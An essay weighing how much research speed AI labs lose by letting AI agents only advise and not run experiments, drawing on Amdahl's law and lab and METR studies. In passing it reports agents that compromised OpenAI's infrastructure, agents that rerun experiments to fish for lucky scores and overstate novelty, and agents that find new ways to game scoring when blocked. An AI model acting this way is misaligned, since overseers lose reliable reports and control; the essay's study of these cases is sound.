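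The agents' reliability varies too much for one set of permissions to suit every task. OpenAI estimates that they succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. This supports granting access by type of task. An agent could have broad permission to monitor runs and still need a person to review everything it writes.

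Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose as Codex spread within the company, reaching a record in August 2026. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew a lot over the same period. And because the count is per person, it doesn't separate jobs that agents launched from jobs that people launched using agent-written code.

High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output, which could mean that people do the planning or just that plans are short. OpenAI gives clearer evidence of people's role when it says that they still choose the priorities and have the final say on scaling up, halting or releasing a system. In the invented project, those people would approve the idea, the budget and the large run, and agents could do much of the work in between. Agents can also lose some of their freedom, as they did in July,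 when OpenAI restricted them after some had compromised its research infrastructure.

Anthropic seems to draw the line in a similar place. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or a little over $22 per hour. They did far better than two human researchers who had spent about a week on the problem, but Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents could test their ideas only at the small scale their budget allowed. To find out earlier whether the method would transfer, they would have needed a larger budget or a person willing to run the larger trial.

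The share of work an AI leads doesn't show how much access it has. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* are more useful for this purpose. They cover the share of research that AI performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. If other companies published the same three measures, outsiders could compare what their agents do with how closely people watch them.

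Google DeepMind appears to have gone further than OpenAI in letting agents decide how to use computing power. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu said on the company's podcast that agents control a share of the computing budget, which they use for their own experiments on the next Gemini model. They choose and run the experiments and manage the budgets, while people can see their reasoning. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) also reports that agents control part of the computing power used to develop Gemini.

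The reports are consistent with what Google had disclosed earlier. In October, most of its code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person, but agents can control a budget while people keep correcting their code. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. However, an executive's remarks on a company podcast are weak evidence, and Google has not disclosed how large the agents' share is or which experiments it covers.

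Where the agents belong on the scale of access depends on those details. With a small, fixed share of the computing power and a limit on the size of each job, they would be bounded experimenters with an unusually free choice of topic. But a small share can still be a lot of computing power. For a company with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, about four times as many as the larger trial in the invented project used. It also matters whether the agents can merge their results into Gemini's shared training code, because a merged change stays in every later run until someone removes it, even after the agents' budget has run out.

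## How much speed is lost if people must carry out the AI's advice?

An AI that can only advise may give a researcher the right answer in seconds. The researcher then has to edit the code, start the job and report the result to the AI, and these steps take as long as they did before. The slowdown depends mainly on how much of a company's research consists of such steps.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the rest limits how much faster the whole program can run. Similarly, if AI speeds up only some of the work in a research project, the remaining work limits how much faster the project can go.

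Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The accelerated part now takes p/s, so the project takes (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the AI becomes so fast that its part takes almost no time, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). The project's speedup cannot exceed that limit, however much the AI improves.

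A hypothetical project takes 100 working days without AI. Advice speeds up 40 of those days tenfold, such as days spent reading logs, diagnosing failures and planning the next test. The project then takes 4 + 60 = 64 days, which is 1.6 times as fast. If the sped-up work took no time at all, the project would be 1.7 times as fast. An AI with access speeds up 90 of the 100 days tenfold, because it also writes the code and runs the jobs. The project then takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast, and it would be 10 times as fast if the sped-up work took no time.

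The percentages are invented, and the answer moves a great deal with p:

| Share of the work that AI accelerates (p) | Speed-up if that work goes 3 times as fast | Speed-up if it goes 10 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Replacing a threefold AI with a tenfold one hardly changes the overall speed in the top row but doubles it in the 90% row. A company that withholds access therefore loses more speed as its models improve. The team with access works 1.8 times as fast as the team with advice when both use the threefold AI, and 3.4 times as fast when both use the tenfold AI. With even faster AI, the advantage can grow to six times.

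The apparent size of the loss also depends on how we measure it. Advice saves 36 days and access saves 81, so advice provides 44% of the time saved. But in the time an unaided team needs for ten projects, a team with advice finishes about 16 and a team with access about 53, so advice provides only 13% of the extra projects. The compounding argument for automated research is about the pace of discovery, so the 13% figure matters more to it.

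Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work and suggests that Claude could handle the rest. That would put p above 90% and the ceiling above 10. Anthropic offers this split as a rough reading of its evidence and has not measured it.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice, a team can do more of what has become cheap. If AI makes it easy to analyse old logs, researchers may learn from them some of what they would otherwise have learned from new experiments. In a July note on how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026) used a more general formula that allows for this. In the notation above, it is:

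S = [p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. METR applies the formula to coding and other research work, with p as the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If σ is 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. METR doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tries a range.

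The loss from withholding access shrinks if researchers can shift their effort towards the work that advice speeds up, but it takes a lot of substitution to make much difference. With the numbers from the example, a σ of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 1.9 for advice and 6.8 for access. A σ of 2, which means that substitution is easy, gives 4.6 and 9.1, so access would still make a team about twice as fast as advice would.

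Good advice can also remove work. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but an adviser may persuade a team to drop an experiment that would have failed. If advice in the example eliminated half of the 60 days that it can't speed up, the project would take 34 days and go 2.9 times as fast, above the ceiling of 1.7 for a fixed list.

The loss is also smaller if the AI prepares everything and people only have to start the jobs. In the invented reinforcement learning project, people had to step in about forty more times if they kept the right to launch small jobs. The delay from adding forty such handovers to the 19-day project depends on how quickly people respond. If each takes an hour, they add five working days, and the project still goes 4.2 times as fast as without AI. If each takes half a day, they add 20 days, and the speed-up falls to 2.6. An agent can work on something else while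 it waits, so a team with several projects would lose less output than these delays suggest.

### Before and after Claude could run code

Anthropic's records of its own code are the closest public data to a comparison of advice with access. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, even though staff had chatbots to suggest code in 2023 and 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting code for engineers to paste. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer, and by the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024.

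Claude wrote nearly all of the additional code. Its share of merged code was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and had risen to over 80% by May 2026. Merged code had grown to eight times the 2024 total, so the part that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude was at most about 1.6 times that total, and other software generated some of it automatically.

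The comparison is useful because the company and the codebase stayed the same while the AI's permissions changed at a known time. Taken at face value, it suggests that two years of advice from the AI did not increase output, and that giving the AI access then multiplied it.

But the models changed as well. Anthropic notes that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. The length of task that Claude could handle grew more than twentyfold around the time it began to run code. The flat line up to 2024 shows how little a weak model's advice helped Anthropic's engineers. Advice from a model as capable as those of 2026 could help far more.

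A trial can separate the two causes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trial with the same design, but with one model and two levels of access, would directly measure the effect of access, for which Anthropic's records provide only indirect evidence.

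Lines of code are a poor measure of the benefit, as Anthropic itself warns. Part of the eightfold increase is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long. The measure also favours access over advice, because an adviser that talks an engineer out of writing an unnecessary program saves weeks of work but reduces the number of lines merged.

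Epoch AI tried to correct for some of this with public code from OpenAI. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that 41 core contributors merged into the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced at least 24 hours' worth of work by this measure, more than anyone could do unaided. A year later the share was 8%, but three quarters of working days still produced less than 12 hours' worth. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

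### What staff believe and what trials find

Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code but depend on people's ability to judge their own speed. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company finds this broadly plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

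Programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, as METR found in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, according to Simon Willison's weblog. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that across 246 tasks, the programmers felt about 20% faster with AI but took 19% longer.

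METR has since run a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In the results, published in February (METR, 2026), the returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, and the new ones about 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Such tasks would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

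METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but the project may not have needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

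If Anthropic's employees overstated their gains in the same proportion, their fourfold estimate would correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. This correction may be too large, because Anthropic told them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The poll also improved on earlier ones at the company, some of which had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) wrote that the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. But a larger sample doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share.

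### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for each employee would be a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve. The best evidence of that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

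Benchmark scores are the main public evidence of how much AI has sped up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's internal index of capabilities has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

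Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Google, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own research. The difference may be because Anthropic has handed more of its work to AI, but the two companies also measured different things.

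Anthropic's estimates of the gain from AI are smaller for measures closer to actual progress. Code output rose eightfold, staff reported a fourfold gain, and the models improved about twice as fast. This pattern is consistent with Amdahl's law. If AI made 57% of the work eight times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole would go about twice as fast. If AI made the affected work only four times as fast, that work would have to be 67% of the total to give the same overall speedup. These shares are only a rough guide, since progress also depends on computing power and on how hard the next discovery is.

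METR's figures also put an upper limit on how much speed a company could have lost so far by refusing access. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2, a loss of 40%. This assumes that AI would have provided no benefit as an adviser, so the loss from withholding access alone should be smaller. The maximum loss is 18% if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold and 53% if it has tripled. The old rate already included some help from AI, which these figures leave out.

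Such a loss is serious for a company in a race, but it is much smaller than the gap between 1.6 and 5.3 in the example. The loss may grow, however. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The table also shows that withholding access sacrifices more speed as the AI gets better at the work.

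### How good the advice is

An adviser's value depends on whether it can tell researchers something they don't already know. Anthropic tested this with records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic looked for a moment when the researcher took a wrong turn and lost time before recovering. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

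Anthropic found 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. The models ran nothing during the test, so it mostly measures the quality of their advice. But they had a detailed record of what had already happened in the session, which an AI adviser would have only if someone pasted it in.

The researchers had chosen badly in all these cases, which made them easier to beat. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those. This also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring answers from another Claude, because that bias should have raised the models' score in both sets.

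Together the two results show why a company would want Claude as an adviser before it wanted Claude in charge. Suppose each of a researcher's decisions resembled either the bad set or the good set. A model that offered a better step for 64% of the bad decisions and 20% of the good ones would beat the researcher more than half the time only if at least 68% of the decisions were bad, and few researchers do that poorly. But an adviser doesn't have to be right most of the time, as long as the researcher can ignore its weaker suggestions. If one decision in ten is bad, Claude could offer a better step in about 6% of all decisions, and each of those steps might save days of wasted work.

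This works only if the researcher can recognise the better suggestion. A researcher who has just made a bad choice thought it was the right one, and may reject good advice for the same reason. Anthropic's test compared the two choices in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often a researcher would have accepted the AI's suggestion. It also doesn't measure what an AI gains from testing its own ideas.

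If the AI's advice keeps researchers from pursuing an unproductive approach, it saves all the time they would have spent on it, including time spent coding and running jobs, which the Amdahl's law calculation assumes advice can't reduce. This is the strongest reason to think that the example's figure of 1.6 is too low.

### The people who remain

The 5.3 may be too high, because people still have a lot to do when an agent has access. OpenAI used an AI classifier to check whether coding agents had succeeded at its researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 on both easy and hard tasks. But over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that it estimated would take a person four to eight hours. The agent may have finished those tasks much sooner. OpenAI also left out tasks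 whose outcome was unclear, and those may have gone worse than the rest.

Steering an agent takes much less time than doing its work, but it can still slow a project considerably. If people spent 15 days correcting and checking the agent in the 19-day project, the project would take 34 days. That would be 2.9 times as fast as without AI, and 1.9 times as fast as with advice instead of 3.4 times. However, the need for steering seems to be falling. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by Claude, rose from about 26% to 76% in the half year to May 2026.

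Faster agents also change what people spend their time on. In the example, the ten days that AI can't speed up are a tenth of the original project but more than half of the 19-day one. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who spent half a day a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four days a week to read eight times as much with the same care. Reviewers who can't keep up may approve code they don't understand. The company reports a similar problem with ideas, since Claude has helped staff start far more projects and tools than they have time to pursue.

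If a person must approve each merge, review slows an AI that proposes changes as much as it slows an agent with more access. An AI that only gives advice creates a smaller review backlog, mainly because people who have to write or paste the code themselves produce less of it. Anthropic could reduce its engineers' workload and recover some of the lost speed by letting its automated reviewer approve routine changes alone. This would also let Claude change shared code without a person's approval.

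## Are an AI's research ideas worth less when it cannot test them?

Amdahl's law covers the time people spend carrying out an AI's advice, but not how good the advice is. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and an AI that never learns which of its ideas failed, or why, may give worse advice. An agent that runs its own experiments gets execution feedback after each one, while an AI that only gives advice needs a person to run the experiment and report what happened.

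### One result a week

Suppose that one idea in twenty works. Finding a good one then takes twenty tests on average. A busy researcher who tries one of an adviser's suggestions each week would need about twenty weeks, while an agent that gets a result every five minutes would need less than two hours. The difference shrinks when the experiments themselves take longer:

| Length of one experiment | Twenty tests by an agent | Twenty tests by a researcher who tries one suggestion a week |
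|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 weeks |
| 2 hours | 40 hours | 20 weeks |
| 3 days | 60 days | 20 weeks |

The agent is about 2,000 times as fast in the top row but only 2.3 times in the bottom row. An AI therefore loses the most rounds of testing when it cannot run small, quick experiments.

The researcher could also test all twenty suggestions in the same week. That would probably turn up a good idea, but the suggestions could not build on one another. In the invented reinforcement learning project, for example, a list written in advance would probably not have included the fix for hard problems, because nobody knew about the flaw until the agent saw the metrics. So testing identifies the ideas that work and also gives the AI the results it needs to improve the ones that don't.

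### Can people pick the good ideas by reading them?

A company could do much less testing if its researchers could recognise a good idea on paper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked whether experts can do this. In their earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from people. They then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could adjust details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from the AI or a person.

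| Average score out of 10 | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall quality, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall quality, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both rounds of review, so the AI's ideas had looked better than they were. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

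Si and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to differences in what reviewers could see. Those who rated a written idea often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Those who rated a finished project looked at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had overlooked. A smaller part of the drop came from six AI ideas that had called for large groups of human raters. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusion.

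Reviewers' scores for the written ideas were mostly poor predictors of the scores for the finished projects. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting once completed. A researcher who skims an AI adviser's suggestions and tries the most appealing one may therefore do little better than by picking at random.

The model was old, and all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, not training them. Newer models may be better at predicting what will work. Anthropic's test of next steps is some evidence for this, although the models in that test could use feedback that researchers had already collected.

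### Feeding the results back

The 2025 study needed more than 4,000 hours of skilled work to test 43 ideas once each. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, automated the testing. Their system takes an idea in plain language, has a language model write the code for it, runs the code on AI chips and returns a score. They used it on two problems. One was a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun, in which each idea got 25 minutes of training. The other was to improve a reinforcement learning method for training a small model on mathematics, similar to the method in the invented project.

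On average, the new algorithms made the mathematics model less accurate. The unmodified method reached an accuracy of 48.0%, while the algorithmic ideas of three leading models averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%. New algorithms also made results worse on average in the speedrun variant. A few very bad runs can pull an average down, so this doesn't prove that most of the ideas failed, but a researcher who picked one at random could expect to lose accuracy.

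Picking the best idea after testing gave a very different result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote fifty ideas for the mathematics problem without any feedback, and the best of them reached 60.4%. In a separate search, the same model received the results of each batch of fifty before writing the next, and it reached 69.4% by the third batch. The single batch without feedback therefore gained about 12 percentage points, compared with 21 for the search. An adviser could have written that single batch, but somebody still had to test all fifty ideas to find the best one.

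The other nine points can't all be attributed to feedback, because by then the search had also tried more ideas. Si and colleagues separated the two effects on the speedrun variant. They let GPT-5 see earlier results as it proposed three batches of 80 ideas, and compared the best of these with the best of 240 ideas it proposed without seeing any results. The two approaches performed equally well at first, but the one with feedback was clearly ahead from the second batch onward. This is the most direct evidence that feedback improves the ideas themselves, although it comes from one model and one problem.

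The full searches didn't take many rounds of feedback either. Each had ten batches, so a person could in principle have carried the results back to the AI ten times. But people could not easily have taken over the testing, which came to 500 ideas for the mathematics problem and 800 for the speedrun variant per model.

The gains had limits. The best pretraining recipe cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human speedrun record was 2.1 minutes. The mathematics result narrowly beat the best student's 68.8% in a Stanford course that set the same problem, and it came largely from careful tuning of settings. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas throughout the search, but the other two models soon stopped improving. Si and colleagues did not check whether the winning ideas would help larger models.

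A model trained on feedback can also learn to favor safe ideas over excellent ones. When Si and colleagues used test scores as rewards to train another model to write ideas, the model's average idea improved but its best idea did not. Versions of two simple changes that reliably earned some reward made up 51 of its 128 ideas for the speedrun variant at the start of training and 119 by the end. Research needs occasional excellent ideas far more than it needs a high average, so this training did not make the model a better researcher.

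### What repeated trials can achieve

Later models have done much more with feedback. In its standard speed-up test for new models, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Persistence helps in this kind of task because the gains multiply. If each successful change makes the code 10% faster, about 15 of them make it 4 times as fast and about 42 make it 52 times as fast. Claude can also clearly tell whether each change made the code faster. But both models could run the code, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects progress in the models, not the effect of access. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same code and let it suggest changes without testing them.

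The agents that worked on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one also had a clear score. The weak model labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The score runs from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, to 1, if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, and each training run took less than two hours.

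The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The people also only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents' project cost about $18,000 in total, so a company could repeat it many times for what it pays one top researcher.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried something close to pure advice. They had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance instead of letting the agents come up with ideas as they worked. This did much worse. Many of the ideas were variations on the same few themes, and many that sounded well founded did not work. An agent choosing its own next step would have dropped those at the first bad result. Wen and colleagues drew these observations from development logs and did not confirm them at full scale.

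The same logs are some evidence that a score alone is poor feedback. Suppose a training run fails because the adjustments to the model's parameters grew out of control. A search that receives only the low score may abandon the whole approach, while an agent that reads the training log can find the cause, correct a setting and try again. An adviser has the same problem as the search if its researcher reports only that an idea "didn't work". An adviser that gets the full log, or a reader that can open it, is at much less of a disadvantage.

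### When the results don't carry over

Feedback from experiments shows what works on the model and data that the agent tested. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods, found on chat data, on mathematics and code. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

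Moving to a production model was even harder. Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's own training systems to apply a method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiments to Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they set up this trial poorly, and they tested only one method. But they note that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

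A later experiment at Anthropic went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. The researchers then let Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%.

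The agents in this last trial got their feedback from the large model itself, so they did not have to rely on small-scale results transferring to it. They also had fewer permissions in one respect, since they could create training data but not change the training method. An agent may therefore need access to a large model more than it needs freedom to rewrite the training code.

### People without feedback

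Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours and could not test anything. Chen and colleagues then carried out all 30 proposals and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents passed the best human proposal for each behaviour after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven behaviours, no human proposal achieved any improvement without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' top score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues also don't consider the comparison fair, because the agents could revise their methods and the people could not. The people's weaker results under this restriction suggest that experienced people, too, do much worse when they can't test their ideas.

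One of the untested human ideas came fairly close to the agents' best. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. As with the fifty mathematics ideas, someone had to test all the proposals to find the good one.

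Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with a human proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that, on problems with a clear score, a good first suggestion adds little to what an agent can find by trial and error. It doesn't mean that human ideas are useless, because all of the agents could read the same survey of earlier research.

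### When testing is not enough

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether agents with generous access could make a real discovery. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to one chip running for about four months, but no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

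On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its method also slowed training, and after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains from changes the rules didn't allow, 15% remained. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and gave up, although the method works. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

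Giving up too early was also the agents' main problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to two agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

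The agents started with reasonable hypotheses and dismissed them after experiments that were too small to show whether they were right. Suppose an idea improves a score by one point on average, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points. If an agent compares one run with the idea to one run without it, the idea will look harmful 36% of the time. With 16 runs of each, this falls to 8%. An agent that tries its boldest ideas first and drops each one after a single bad result will often end up with a conventional idea.

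The researchers who wrote the two papers noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and they were impressed by the agents' reviews of earlier research. The agents might have contributed more as advisers, though Kirgis and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The agents' untested suggestions resembled approaches that experts had pursued for months, but their tested conclusions were not worth publishing.

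The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work.

Results from a newer benchmark suggest the same thing. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning research challenges when given 12 hours and powerful chips.

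These failures can be reconciled with a score of 0.97 in five days because the results were compared with different baselines. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with a week of tuning by two people. Epoch AI compared its agents with a published success, which is the best of many things researchers tried. The problems also differed in how much judgment they required. The two unpublished papers had no score to improve, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

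An AI may still need access to deliver most of its value, even if access alone isn't enough. But because it isn't enough, a company loses less by withholding it today. The loss is large for problems with a clear score and experiments that need few resources, and may be close to nothing for open-ended problems.

### The cost of checking

Both agents in InnovationEval also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest scores. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. The agents' reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented familiar methods as new.

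How common this is depends on the setting and on what people count. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). Two thirds of those were repeated tries for a lucky score. Kirgis and colleagues went through their agents' records and code and found no significant misreporting. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers on open scientific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

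A low rate of cheating can still do harm, because people look only at the highest scores and inflated results tend to be among them. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. Wen and colleagues had more trouble, because their agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had not foreseen any of these, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

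Whether access still saves time depends on how many false successes people have to check. Suppose that five of an AI's 100 ideas work. With an adviser, a researcher spends a day testing each idea and needs 100 days, or 20 days per discovery. An agent tests all 100 by itself and reports only those that seem to work. The researcher spends two days checking each report, because it takes time to read the code, repeat the experiment and look for shortcuts. The outcome then depends on the agent:

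| What the agent reports | Days of checking | Real discoveries | Days per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes, 5 of them real | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 successes, 5 of them real | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 successes, 2 of them real | 20 | 2 | 10 |

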